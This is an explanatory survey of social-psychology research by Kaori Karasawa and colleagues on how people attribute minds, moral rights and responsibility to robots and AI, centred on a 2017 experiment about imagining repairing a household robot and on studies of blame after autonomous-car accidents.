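# Kaori Karasawa on the perceived moral status and moral patiency of robots

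## What psychologists knew about perceived minds and moral standing before 2017

Social psychologists study when people credit machines with thoughts or feelings, and whether doing so changes how they treat the machines. This work is part of research on mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to an entity, whether or not it has them. Much of that research concerns people, animals and borderline cases such as fetuses and patients in a vegetative state, and robots became another borderline case. The question had some practical importance by January 2017, when a committee of the European Parliament recommended considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for robots. A few months later, *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2017) reported an experiment on whether people who imagine helping a robot come to see feelings in it, and whether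 they then hesitate to throw it away.

Kaori Karasawa, the senior member of that team, is a professor of social psychology at the University of Tokyo. She took her doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1992, taught at Nagoya University, and moved to Tokyo in 2006. She trained in attribution research, the study of how people explain behaviour and assign responsibility for it. Her University of Tokyo CV describes a programme on "mind reading and moral judgments" that starts from the same concern: people infer what others intend, want and feel, judge them on that basis, and then help, blame or forgive them. Working with engineers, she has extended the programme to robots and artificial intelligence, though most of her publications are about humans. (Minoru Karasawa, who co-edited a 2018 book on prejudice to which she contributed a chapter, is a different person.)

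### Moral status, patients and agents

A being has moral status, or moral standing, if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something. Kicking a neighbour's car wrongs the neighbour, but most people think kicking the neighbour's dog also wrongs the dog, because a dog, unlike a car, has moral status.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, give the example of a puppy, which people protect from harm but do not blame for injustice. A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and be responsible for it, such as an adult who steals a wallet. Most adults are both, since a person who can steal a wallet can also have one stolen. Corporations are almost solely agents, because people hold them responsible but grant them few rights.

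Whether a robot really is a moral patient is a philosophical question that no survey can settle. Psychologists measure perceived moral status, meaning whom people take to be a patient or an agent. Gray, Young and Waytz focus on perception because nobody has direct access to another mind. Self-reports and brain measurements don't fully solve this problem, so people have to rely on how things seem to them, and they often disagree. An owner who is sure that her robot vacuum cleaner suffers may be mistaken, but her belief can still change how she treats it.

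### Two dimensions of perceived mind

Psychologists had generally assumed that people rank minds on a single scale, from a rock, which has no mind, to a human adult, who has a full one. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) tested this assumption in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* with an online survey about thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a pet dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals by sight and sound and sends its own through gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling.

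Each respondent picked one mental capacity and compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a five-point scale. For pain, for example, they rated whether the girl was more able to feel it than the chimpanzee, less able, or equally able. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities, and six more collected personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

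The researchers then averaged the ratings and looked for capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next. The technique, factor analysis, reduces many correlated measures to a few underlying dimensions. Two came out:

- **Experience**, the perceived capacity to feel, covered eleven capacities: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
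- **Agency**, the perceived capacity to plan, remember and control oneself, covered seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Together, the two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the ratings, although Experience alone accounted for 88%. Some capacities follow mainly one dimension, while others follow both. Gray and colleagues published the loadings, which show how closely each capacity follows each dimension, with 1 as the maximum. Hunger loads at .97 on Experience and .15 on Agency, and self-control shows the reverse pattern. Consciousness falls only narrowly under Experience, with loadings of .71 on Experience and .69 on Agency.

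Respondents saw much Agency and little Experience in God. The robot's profile was similar but less extreme. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) summarise it as low experience and moderate agency in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*. Theriault and Young (2014) contrast the robot with a baby. People can imagine a robot forming complex goals but find it harder to imagine one in pain or afraid. They readily attribute sensations to a baby, though they recognise that it can barely act on an intention. The answers also varied by respondent. For instance, Republicans saw less Agency in the robot than Democrats did.

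The personal judgments linked these dimensions to morality. In one survey, respondents supposed that both characters had caused a person's death and said which deserved more punishment. Across the thirteen characters, their answers correlated at .82 with Agency and .22 with Experience. In another, respondents imagined being forced to harm one of the two characters and said which would be more painful to harm. Those answers correlated at .85 with Experience and .26 with Agency. The other four judgments, which included liking a character and thinking it has a soul, correlated with both dimensions. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency is linked to moral agency and hence responsibility, and perceived experience to moral patiency and hence rights. On this account, people should assign a robot some blame for harm it causes but see very little need to protect it from harm.

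Gray, Young and Waytz later wrote that participants in the survey assessed whether entities deserved moral rights, but none of the six personal judgments mentioned rights. The closest was the one about harm, and as Tanibe and colleagues point out, it is unclear what respondents took "harm" to mean for something they thought could not feel pain.

The other limitation is that the evidence was correlational. People least wanted to hurt the characters they thought most able to feel. Seeing feelings in a dog might make people want to protect it, but wanting to protect it might also make them see feelings. A third factor, such as how closely a character resembles a healthy human, might cause both. Later work that Gray, Young and Waytz review has the same limitation. People who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire attributed less experience to adults, children and animals, which fits the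 theory but doesn't establish the cause.

### The harm-made mind

In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) ran experiments on the less obvious direction of influence, from moral judgments to perceptions of mind. They used vignettes, short stories with several versions, and gave each group of participants a different one. If the groups' answers differed, the change in the story was the likely cause.

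In the robot story, participants read about George, a complex social robot that could make several thousand movements and detect and display emotions such as happiness, surprise and fear. In one version, George's caretaker, Dr. Richardson, regularly re-oiled the robot's circuits. In the other, he regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel because he envied the robot's creator. Participants then rated whether George was conscious and to what extent it could feel pain and had certain other capacities from the 2007 survey.

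Those who read about the stabbing rated George as more capable of pain and as having more agency and experience in general. *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*, a summary of the research by its publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people also credited the victims with capacities that have little to do with being hurt, such as self-control and planning for the future. George's emotional displays can't explain the difference, because both versions included them. Wieringa and colleagues note that unintentional harm did not have the same effect.

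The pattern also appeared with victims other than robots. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot! How Morality Muddles Perception of a Mind* describes the companion stories. In one, a nurse secretly unplugs the food supply of Ann, a patient in a permanent vegetative state, because a relative has promised her money if Ann dies. In another, a mortician violates a corpse. Readers attributed more mind to both victims. The smallest effect that Ward and colleagues reported was 0.38 standard deviations, which is modest but not trivial, and later teams have mostly found smaller ones. These effects are differences between two groups of readers, so nearly everyone in both groups could still have doubted that George felt anything.

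A fifth experiment gave the opposite result. Participants who read about Sharon, an ordinary conscious woman, being physically abused by her boss attributed less mind to her, including less capacity for pain, than those who read that her boss behaved normally. This agrees with older research on dehumanization, in which people play down the minds of victims. Gray, Young and Waytz mention a study of prison staff in which executioners dehumanized inmates more than guards or support staff did. Ward and colleagues reconciled the two findings by proposing that harm increases the mind people perceive in victims who seemed to have little or none beforehand, but decreases it in victims who seemed to have a full mind. They left it to others to find where the effect reverses. Robots of the time scored low on experience, so harm would presumably have increased the mind people perceived in them.

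### Dyadic completion

Why would stabbing a machine make it seem more able to feel? Ward and colleagues drew on a theory that Gray, Young and Waytz had set out the year before. It holds that people understand moral acts through a mental template with two roles, an agent who intends something and a patient who feels the result. This pair is the moral dyad. Applied to George, the explanation runs as follows:

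1. The reader sees Dr. Richardson stab the robot out of envy. There is a clear agent with a bad intention, and the act looks wrong.
2. A wrong act, on the template, needs someone who suffers from it.
3. The only candidate is George, and robots do not ordinarily strike people as able to suffer.
4. The reader fills the empty role anyway, by attributing to George the capacity that the role calls for, which is pain.

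Gray, Young and Waytz think this process, dyadic completion, happens intuitively. They compare it to the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see a triangle that isn't there because the surrounding shapes suggest one. Ward and colleagues call the result an intuitive error.

The theory also predicts that people make the reverse inference, from a sufferer to someone to blame. Gray, Young and Waytz cite the animal trials of medieval France, where a court hanged a pig that had been found beside a dead child. They also cite a correlation across American states between poor health and strong belief in God, which is weaker evidence because states differ in many ways. An experiment with electric shocks provides more direct evidence about the step from agent to patient. Participants felt more pain when they believed that the other person had shocked them on purpose, even though the voltage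 was the same.

The template doesn't explain all of Ward and colleagues' findings. Gray, Young and Waytz also argue that people typecast others as either agents or patients, so a victim seems more sensitive to pain, less capable of intention and less blameworthy. If so, people should have attributed more experience to the stabbed robot and, if anything, less agency, but they attributed more of both. Perhaps people who grant an entity one mental capacity tend to grant it the rest, which is a different mechanism from filling an empty role and would fit the 2007 survey, where ratings of most capacities rose and fell together.

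### What nobody had tested

Tanibe and colleagues saw three gaps in this work. The most basic was that Ward and colleagues had studied only harm. The template is supposed to apply to good acts as well as bad ones, so a kind act should also require a patient, one who can feel pleasure. A study that Gray, Young and Waytz mention in a footnote hinted at this. People in it enjoyed a massage more when someone gave it intentionally, but they were humans who could feel the massage anyway. Helping is also more realistic than harming, since manufacturers build household robots to be useful and owners have more occasion to look after them than to harm them.

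Participants had also only read about what Dr. Richardson did to George, never about doing something to George themselves. The Tokyo team expected this to matter because people attend more to their inner states when they assess their own behaviour than when they assess someone else's. A person who imagines repairing a robot is aware of her own good intention, which should make the agent's role more vivid and strengthen the need for a patient.

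Finally, nobody had tested whether the effect changed how people would treat the robot afterwards. Ward and colleagues measured only the perception of mind. Gray and colleagues had found only a correlation between perceived experience and reluctance to harm, and they left "harm" undefined. Tanibe and colleagues wanted to know whether a change in perceived feeling would carry over to specific acts, including throwing away a robot that still works.

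## The 2017 experiment on helping a robot

Tanibe and colleagues addressed all three gaps with one short story about a household robot that breaks down. All three authors designed the study. Tanibe ran it, analysed the data and wrote the first draft, while Karasawa supervised the work and obtained the funding.

### The story and the design

Participants imagined visiting a relative whose family owns HK-12, a humanlike robot that cleans, does the washing and plays with the children. The family has had HK-12 for a few years and it is precious to them. On this visit nobody has done the housework, and the participant finds HK-12 moving its hands and arms meaninglessly, unable to work. The story then ended in one of four ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

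| | Repair | Move |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor** | You worry about HK-12 and repair it with a screwdriver. | You move HK-12 to an adjacent room. |
| **Observer** | Your relative worries about HK-12 and repairs its chest, holding a screwdriver in the right hand. | Your relative lifts HK-12 by grasping its chest and moves it to an adjacent room. |

The experiment has a 2 × 2 design because what happens to the robot and who does it vary independently. Researchers can therefore test whether repairing the robot changes people's ratings and whether it changes them more for actors than for observers. The second effect is called an interaction.

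Nobody harms the robot in any of the four stories. The researchers asked participants how they would feel about hitting HK-12 or throwing it away, but only to measure their attitudes. The experiment therefore can't show whether kindness raises perceived mind as much as cruelty does, and it isn't a replication of the stabbing experiment by Ward and colleagues.

Tanibe and colleagues made four predictions:

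- **1a.** People attribute more mind to a robot, especially the capacity for pleasure, when someone helps it than when someone treats it neutrally.
- **1b.** This effect is stronger when people imagine helping the robot themselves.
- **2a.** People who imagine helping the robot, or watching someone help it, have more positive attitudes toward it.
- **2b.** The perceived capacity for pleasure mediates the effect on attitudes. In other words, help makes the robot seem more able to feel pleasure, and this in turn improves attitudes.

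They chose pleasure as the counterpart of pain in the harm experiments.

### Participants and questions

The authors and five undergraduate assistants sent the survey link to people they knew. The analysis covers 129 respondents, 65 women and 64 men, with a median age of 20. They answered in Japanese, and half of them spent 32 seconds or less reading the story.

The article makes a small error in giving the number of people excluded as 31. Of the 186 people who opened the survey, 57 were left out of the analysis: 26 did not finish, 24 could not correctly answer questions about the story, four spent too little or too much time on the page, and three gave suspicious answers to check questions. The figure of 31 omits the 26 who did not finish. More seriously, the article does not report how many people were lost from each of the four stories. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the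 outset, but they may stop being comparable if one story loses more people than another.

Before the story, participants filled in a questionnaire on psychopathy, a personality trait marked by callousness toward others. Afterwards they rated how good or bad the behaviour in the story was, then rated HK-12 on the 18 mental capacities from the 2007 survey, using a seven-point scale.

Participants answered the questions about attitudes last. They rated how far they agreed with five statements about moral rights: that people should treat HK-12 with compassion, protect it from harm and treat it as equal to humans, and that it is morally wrong to harm it or to throw it away. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score. Participants also rated how reluctant they would be to throw HK-12 away when it still works, and to hit it with a bat. The researchers chose throwing it away because owners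 are likely to face that choice, and hitting it because physical violence is a typical moral violation.

### What changed and for whom

Participants rated repairing the robot at 5.36 out of 7 and moving it at 4.16, so the two acts differed as intended. The rating for moving it was close to the neutral midpoint. Participants' ratings of HK-12's capacities divided into experience and agency, with the same items under each as in 2007.

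The table gives the main results as p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the story had no effect. Psychologists usually treat values below .05 as significant, and many call values between .05 and .10 marginal.

| Measure | Interaction | Repair vs move, actors | Repair vs move, observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for pleasure | .035 | .004 | .872 |
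| All eleven experience items | .075 | .087 | .463 |
| Moral rights | .071 | .039 | .730 |
| Reluctance to throw away | .010 | .031 | .144 |
| Reluctance to hit | .786 | not reported | not reported |

Actors who imagined repairing HK-12 credited it with more capacity for pleasure than actors who imagined moving it. They also granted it more moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away. Among observers, repair had no significant effect on any measure.

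The evidence is strongest for pleasure. It is weaker for experience as a whole, which could mean that help affects pleasure in particular, as the theory predicts, or that the pleasure result was partly luck. For rights, the effect among actors is significant but the interaction is only marginal. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ. Testing several outcomes also makes a false positive more likely. A common precaution is to divide the .05 threshold by the number of outcomes. With four (pleasure, rights, discarding and hitting), the threshold becomes .0125, and among actors only the effect on pleasure meets it.

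Part of the interaction for discarding (F = 6.89, p = .010) comes from the observers. Its F is larger than the one for actors alone (F = 4.78), and with these numbers that can happen only if observers showed the opposite pattern, with those whose relative repaired HK-12 somewhat *less* reluctant to throw it away than those whose relative moved it. The theory doesn't predict this difference, and it may well be noise (p = .144), but it makes the contrast between actors and observers look sharper than the effect on actors alone would.

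Repairing the robot made no difference to how reluctant participants were to hit it. Tanibe and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, meaning that scores were already too high to rise much. Most people would be unwilling to hit anything with a bat. Average scores were above five in every group, though the article describes the scale as six-point in one place and seven-point in another. If the six-point description is right, as the wording of the question suggests, a ceiling effect is quite plausible. Actors were more reluctant than observers to hit HK-12 (p = .048), whether they had repaired it or only moved it. Tanibe and colleagues had not predicted this difference.

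Psychopathy had a clearer effect than the story did. People who scored higher on it attributed less capacity for pleasure to HK-12 (p = .001), less experience overall (p < .001) and fewer moral rights (p = .002). This pattern had not appeared for robots in the earlier survey on psychopathy. The Tokyo team suspected that people in that survey had credited robots with so little experience that callous respondents could hardly rate them lower.

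### How large the effects were

For the effect of repair on actors' ratings of pleasure, Tanibe and colleagues report a partial eta squared of .143. This statistic is the share of variation that an effect accounts for, once variation due to the other factors in the analysis is set aside. For a comparison of two groups, it follows from the F statistic and the error degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size:

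partial η² = F / (F + error degrees of freedom)

The article gives F(1, 124) = 8.54, so the effect size should be 8.54 / 132.54, or about .064. Getting .143 requires 51 degrees of freedom instead of 124. The other effect sizes for actors also fit 51, and the one for observers' reluctance to discard fits 72. This kind of analysis uses three degrees of freedom, so these numbers imply 54 actors and 75 observers, a total of exactly 129.

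Most likely, .143 describes variation among the actors alone, while the F statistic comes from a test that used the whole sample. The p-values are unaffected, but .143 is not comparable with the article's other effect sizes, such as .035 for the interaction. Comparing them directly would overstate the actor effect relative to the others.

The calculation also shows that the groups were small. Tanibe and colleagues do not state the group sizes, but with 54 actors, about 27 people read each of the two actor stories. The two groups differed in perceived pleasure by roughly 0.8 standard deviations, about twice the smallest effect in the harm experiments (0.38). Groups of 27 would detect an effect of 0.38 only a little more than a quarter of the time. When a small study finds a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too high, so a larger repetition would probably find less than 0.8. Tanibe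 and colleagues published their data file with the article, so other researchers can check the group sizes and rerun the tests.

### Does perceived pleasure lead to moral concern?

Prediction 2b concerns a chain from imagined help to perceived pleasure to moral concern. The researchers estimated the strength of the whole chain, called the indirect effect, by bootstrapping. A computer drew 5,000 random samples from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once in a sample, and recalculated the effect for each. The spread of the results indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

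Among actors, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect was 0.092 to 0.659 for moral rights and 0.097 to 0.862 for reluctance to throw the robot away. Both intervals are above zero, which is consistent with the predicted chain of effects, but they are wide. If the units are points on the six-point scales, the indirect effect on rights could be anywhere from under a tenth of a point to about two thirds of a point. Among observers, both intervals included zero (–0.090 to 0.084 for rights and –0.217 to 0.184 for discarding), as expected, since repair had not changed their ratings of pleasure.

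The paper reports that perceived pleasure "completely mediated" the effects among actors. This usually means that the story has no significant remaining effect once the analysis accounts for the pleasure ratings. With 54 people, though, the analysis could easily miss a moderate remaining effect.

The more serious problem is that the researchers manipulated the story but only measured perceived pleasure. Random assignment supports the claim that imagining help raised ratings of pleasure, but the link between pleasure and moral concern is still a correlation, as it was in the 2007 survey. Imagining the repair may have made people fond of HK-12, and that fondness may have raised their ratings of both pleasure and moral concern. Participants also rated the robot's mind before they answered the questions about rights, so some may have adjusted their later answers to match the earlier ones.

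A third factor, such as psychopathy, could easily produce this correlation. Callous participants attributed less pleasure to HK-12 and granted it fewer rights, which alone would make the two sets of answers correlate. The researchers controlled for psychopathy when they compared the groups, but they do not mention doing so in the mediation analysis. A better test of the second link would change perceived pleasure directly. For instance, researchers could tell some participants that engineers had built HK-12 to enjoy things and tell others that they had not, then compare the rights each group granted.

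Tanibe, in *人工知能に対する認知とその社会的影響* (a thesis on perceptions of artificial intelligence and their social effects), draws a stronger conclusion from what appears to be the same experiment. In the abstract, Tanibe presents both hypotheses as supported and the mutual influence of mind perception and moral judgment as demonstrated, without mentioning that the effects appeared only among actors. The evidence that moral acts influence perceived mind is experimental but limited to actors, while the evidence for the reverse influence rests on the mediation analysis.

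### Why observers might not have responded

The observer result is hard to reconcile with dyadic completion. Participants in the harm experiments were also observers, and they attributed more pain to the robot. Wieringa and colleagues found the same in two replications. If people also infer a patient from a kind act, watching a relative repair HK-12 should have had some effect.

Tanibe and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a short text may not have been vivid enough for people who played no part in the events. Second, negative events have more psychological impact than positive ones, and people more readily look for an intentional agent behind a bad outcome. Observers of a repair may therefore have paid little attention to the relative's intentions. If so, they would not have seen the repair as a moral act and would have had no reason to see the robot as a moral patient.

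Vividness can't be the whole explanation, since people in the harm experiments also read short texts about someone else's actions. The second explanation is more promising, but participants' ratings of the behaviour don't give it much support. Actors and observers both rated repairing HK-12 as better than moving it, and the gap did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .304). Observers evidently saw the repair as good, but they may have meant that it was useful rather than morally good, since the question asked only how good or bad the behaviour was.

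It is also possible that observers respond, but weakly. With 75 observers, the data are compatible with an effect on perceived pleasure of up to about half a standard deviation, larger than the smallest effect in the harm experiments. The authors conclude that further research must determine whether people complete the dyad when someone else does a good deed.

### What else could explain the actor effect

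The repair stories differed from the neutral stories in more than whether someone helped. In the actor's repair story, participants read that they "worried about HK-12", and the neutral story has no such phrase. People usually worry about someone who can fare well or badly, so the wording may have suggested that HK-12 could too. The phrase also told participants that they cared about the robot, and those who accepted that may have rated it more generously. The observer result doesn't rule this out, because observers read only that their relative was worried, which gave them no reason to think they cared themselves.

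A defender of the theory could reply that worry belongs in the story because a moral agent needs a good intention. Even so, the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind act from the effect of the worry. Two more stories would help: one in which the participant worries about HK-12 but only moves it, and one in which the participant repairs it as a routine chore.

The repair also changed the robot, so participants who read about it were presumably thinking of a working robot when they answered, while those in the neutral groups had left HK-12 broken in the next room. A working robot may seem more capable of everything, including pleasure, and more worth keeping. The researchers partly dealt with this by asking about throwing HK-12 away "when it still works", but the statement in the rights scale that it is wrong to throw HK-12 away has no such condition.

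The observer result is more useful here, because observers also compared a repaired robot with a broken one, yet their ratings of pleasure hardly differed. If the robot's condition were enough to raise the ratings, it should have raised theirs too. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but doesn't rule it out. The observer groups were too small to exclude a modest effect, and people may care more that a machine works when they have repaired it themselves. The observer stories also added physical details, such as the relative grasping the robot's chest, so the actor and observer versions differed in more than who acted.

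The agency ratings could provide a further check. If a working robot seems more capable in general, actors who repaired HK-12 should also have rated it higher on memory, planning and communication. Participants rated all three, but the paper includes no comparison between the groups.

Dyadic completion faces another difficulty in this story because the kind act already benefits humans. Repairing HK-12 gives the relative's family their household help back, so a reader could see the repair as kind without attributing any feelings to the robot. In the stabbing story, by contrast, the robot was the only possible victim. The theory can still explain the result if participants thought they were being kind to HK-12 and not to the family, but the main reason to think they did is the phrase about worry.

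Research on imagined contact suggests a different mechanism. Wullenkord and Eyssel (2019), in *Original data set used for analyses from Imagine how to behave*, describe the finding that imagining an interaction with a member of another human group reduces negative attitudes and anxiety and makes people more willing to meet. They tested whether imagining contact also improves interaction with robots. Contact alone can't explain why repairing HK-12 had more effect than moving it, since actors imagined handling the robot in both stories, but a friendly encounter might have more effect than a neutral one. Imagined contact would also explain why actors were more reluctant than observers to hit HK-12, whether they had imagined repairing it or moving it.

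### From a story to a real robot

Tanibe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their experiment met a robot, and that the answers may not predict how people would behave with one. They also gave few details about HK-12, although a robot's appearance affects how people see it. They cite a study in which people liked a robot better, and saw it as more humanlike, when its name and place of production marked it as part of their own group. People may likewise respond more warmly to a robot that a family regards as precious than to an ordinary appliance.

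The authors expected real interaction to change attitudes considerably, since just imagining it had some effect. Participants in *One size fits all?* interacted with a physical social robot over three days. The researchers expected this to make people more considerate toward it in small choices, such as one between a yellow and a blue pen, but found no prosocial behaviour at any point. This doesn't contradict the HK-12 experiment, because those participants had not rescued the robot from a breakdown, and leaving someone a choice of pens is a much smaller matter than throwing a robot away. But it is risky, given this result, to assume that time spent with a real robot will strengthen the attitudes people reported after half a minute of reading.

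## Karasawa's later work on AI responsibility, moral standing and rights, 2017–2021

Tanibe and Karasawa also studied the other half of the moral dyad, whether a machine can seem like a moral agent. In *Responsibility judgments toward traffic accidents by autonomous cars* (2017), a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, they asked whether people hold a self-driving car's AI responsible when the car kills someone. The 2007 survey gave some reason to expect that people would, since characters with more perceived agency seemed to deserve more punishment and the robot's perceived agency was moderate. But nobody knows what an AI would find painful, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to take responsibility. The researchers therefore asked about specific sanctions as well as responsibility in general.

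### A fatal accident and four sanctions

The researchers recruited 51 participants on a university campus, with a median age of 25. Participants first answered five questions about their tendency to anthropomorphize, such as whether they sometimes think that the things around them have humanlike minds. Then they read about U, an office worker who commutes in a car that the AI drives entirely. A woman starts to cross at a junction with poor visibility, and the car is slow to brake. It brakes hard at almost the moment U notices her, but hits and kills her.

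Participants rated how much the AI, the manufacturer and the user had each caused the accident, and how responsible each was for it. They also rated four sanctions: banning the car from use, which the researchers intended as a punishment for the AI; halting sales of the model; making the manufacturer pay compensation; and making the user pay compensation. All ratings used five-point scales.

The table shows how strongly each responsibility rating predicted support for each sanction, with the other ratings and the tendency to anthropomorphize held constant. A coefficient of .370 means that people who rated the manufacturer's responsibility one standard deviation higher supported the sanction .370 standard deviations more. Asterisks mark coefficients with p-values below .05.

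| Responsibility assigned to | Ban the car | Halt sales | Manufacturer pays | User pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | –.047 | –.073 | –.006 | .041 |
| Manufacturer | .370* | .509* | .582* | .109 |
| User | .056 | –.064 | –.163 | .696* |

Holding the AI responsible did not predict support for any of the sanctions, including the one aimed at the AI. Support for banning the car depended on how responsible people thought the manufacturer was.

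Tanibe and Karasawa concluded that people did not treat the AI as responsible in its own right. If people had seen it as an independent agent, those who held it more responsible should have held the manufacturer less responsible. Instead, the two ratings were weakly and positively correlated (r = .27, p = .065). With about fifty participants, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to .5, which makes a trade-off unlikely. The researchers inferred that participants rating the AI's responsibility were judging the manufacturer.

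The sanctions are weaker evidence for this conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have seen the ban as another punishment for the manufacturer. The ban could also have been a precaution, since people can want a dangerous car off the road without thinking it guilty. The researchers suggest studying other treatments of machines, such as physically destroying them, to find out whether any treatment counts as punishing a machine.

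Inohara (2022), in *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* (a survey of recent debate on the moral status of robots), summarises the philosopher Kenneth Himma's argument that only a conscious being can be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be open to punishment and punishment aims to cause an unpleasant mental state. If ordinary people reason in a similar way, a machine that seems unable to feel will also seem unable to bear responsibility, however well it plans. Perceived experience would then matter for moral agency as well as for patiency.

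The tendency to anthropomorphize had an unexpected effect. Among people low in it, those who thought the AI had caused the accident held both the AI and the manufacturer more responsible. Tanibe and Karasawa suggest that these participants saw the car as an ordinary product with a defect. People high in it rated the manufacturer's responsibility at about 3 to 4 out of 5 whether or not they thought the AI was the cause. They may have blamed the company for selling something it could not control. The researchers expect this second pattern to become more common as people come to see AI as autonomous. A manufacturer could then not escape blame by pointing out that the AI made the decision. The evidence for this prediction is limited, because the study had only 51 participants and its questionnaire asked about objects in general. The researchers say future studies should measure how people perceive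 the particular AI.

### Fault and the duty to put things right

Tanibe and Karasawa (2021), in *The attribution of responsibility to the manufacturer and/or user after an accident*, again asked about a pedestrian's death, but with better questions. They measured whether participants thought autonomous machines had mental capacities such as intention, and they distinguished responsibility as fault for the accident from responsibility as the duty to deal with the problem afterwards. Karasawa had long worked with this kind of distinction. The University of Tokyo's *Publications* list includes her 1992 paper on "onset and offset responsibility".

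People who saw the AI as a cause of the accident also tended to see the manufacturer and the user as causes. Those who attributed intention and similar capacities to autonomous machines saw the manufacturer as a cause. Tanibe and Karasawa concluded that people regard AI as autonomous but not as acting independently of humans. Some of the agreement between the ratings could arise because participants who favour the upper end of the scale rate every cause highly. Asking people to divide 100 points among the three parties would remove that problem, but it would force a trade-off on people who see none.

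People assigned the two kinds of responsibility, blame and the duty to solve the problem, on different grounds. Tanibe (2022), in *人工知能による判断の自動化と道徳的問題* (an article on automated decisions and morality), explains that people blamed the manufacturer or the user to the extent that they thought that party had caused the death. But the more they saw the AI as the cause, the more they thought the manufacturer should solve the problem, even after the analysis accounted for how far they thought the manufacturer was a cause. People can therefore think a company has a duty to address its machine's behaviour without thinking the company is at fault for it. These findings are correlational, since the researchers did not vary how autonomous the car was.

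### Autonomy, feeling and moral standing

Karasawa discussed these ideas more broadly in *自由意志信念や認知の社会心理学的帰結* (2021), the final report on a 2016–2019 grant for research with philosophers on beliefs about free will. The report covers machines in one short passage. It describes experiments showing that people's attributions of responsibility and moral standing to AI depend on whether they think it makes decisions autonomously. Beliefs about the "algorithm", the mechanism by which the AI decides, influenced these attributions more than belief in free will did. Karasawa also suggests that when people anthropomorphize an AI that has caused an accident, they may assign more blame to everyone connected with it, including parties who contributed little, and demand more compensation from them.

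The passage includes no numbers, sample sizes or description of the experiments, so we can't tell how strong these effects were. It also leaves out which beliefs about algorithms raised or lowered moral standing. People might be more likely to see engineers as the real decision-makers if they think a car follows rules the engineers wrote than if they think it learned from data, but this is a guess. It is less surprising that belief in free will mattered little. According to the same report, Japanese respondents understand free will as choosing according to one's own state of mind, without constraint. A belief about whether humans can do that needn't affect anyone's opinion of a car.

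The report's apparent conflict with the car studies disappears if autonomy is necessary for responsibility but not enough. In those studies, people thought the AI was autonomous but still did not hold it responsible in its own right. Autonomy evidently makes some difference, since Tanibe describes earlier experiments in which people held robots and AI somewhat responsible for harm, with averages below the midpoint of the scale, but a vending machine hardly responsible at all.

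The report is harder to reconcile with the HK-12 experiment, where perceived pleasure appeared to mediate the effect of helping on moral rights. Pleasure is a form of experience, whereas autonomous decision-making is closer to agency. The wording may be part of the problem, because the report's Japanese term, *dōtokuteki tachiba* (literally "moral position"), could cover the position of a responsible agent as well as that of a patient. If Karasawa meant the position of an agent, the findings concern different things and both fit the 2007 survey.

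If she meant the latter, there are still ways to reconcile them. People who see a machine making its own decisions may assume that it has feelings and grant it rights for that reason. Or autonomy and feelings may each earn some moral concern separately. The HK-12 story can't distinguish these possibilities because it varied what happened to the robot but not its autonomy. An experiment could ask participants about the rights and responsibility of four robots: one that only makes its own decisions, one that only has feelings, one that does both and one that does neither. If autonomy affects rights only because it suggests feelings, participants who firmly believe a robot has no feelings should not grant it more rights for being autonomous.

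Under her next grant, for 2020–2024, Karasawa turned toward experience. The project outline describes a study of how perceiving a "feeling mind", one with pain and emotion, affects moral judgment, and "artefacts and consciousness" is among its keywords. Her team collected exploratory data on attitudes to AI in the first year. The clearest relevant result in her 2022 progress report concerns older people during the pandemic. Respondents who saw older people as vulnerable, which the report treats as part of experience, were more protective of them. This did not hold for respondents with a strong aversion to infection, so perceiving that a person can suffer evidently doesn't always lead to concern.

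The laboratory's publication list stops in 2022 and includes no paper on the moral standing of robots after the HK-12 experiment. Karasawa's technology papers from the last years of the list are about whether the public accepts automated vehicles, smart cities and the collection of personal data, though she gave an invited talk in 2018 on perceiving subjective states in robots. Tanibe held a fellowship from 2018 to 2020 to study how robots elicit help from people, a topic that follows naturally from HK-12. Tanibe completed surveys on care robots and self-driving cars but left some of the planned experiments undone. Tanibe later led a project called *An empirical investigation of the expectations of AI's ethical decisions* from 2022 to 2024, according to KAKEN, Japan's database of research grants.

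### Redesigning the concept of responsibility

In her grant report, Karasawa argues that theories linking responsibility to autonomous action need rebuilding. She favours conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of a concept so that it serves people better. In 2019 she and the philosopher Kazuhisa Todayama published a book on this method, *〈概念工学〉宣言!* ("A Manifesto for Conceptual Engineering"), with Nagoya University Press. Its subtitle presents the method as a joint project of philosophy and psychology.

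Todayama explains the idea most fully in *シンギュラリティと人類の生存に関する総合的研究* (2020), the final report of a project on superintelligent machines. KAKEN lists Karasawa as a co-investigator on that project. In Todayama's account, concepts are artefacts like medicines and cars, so people can improve them. For example, somebody invented the concept of human rights and others passed it on, which is why a person whom the state jails without reason can think "I don't deserve this".

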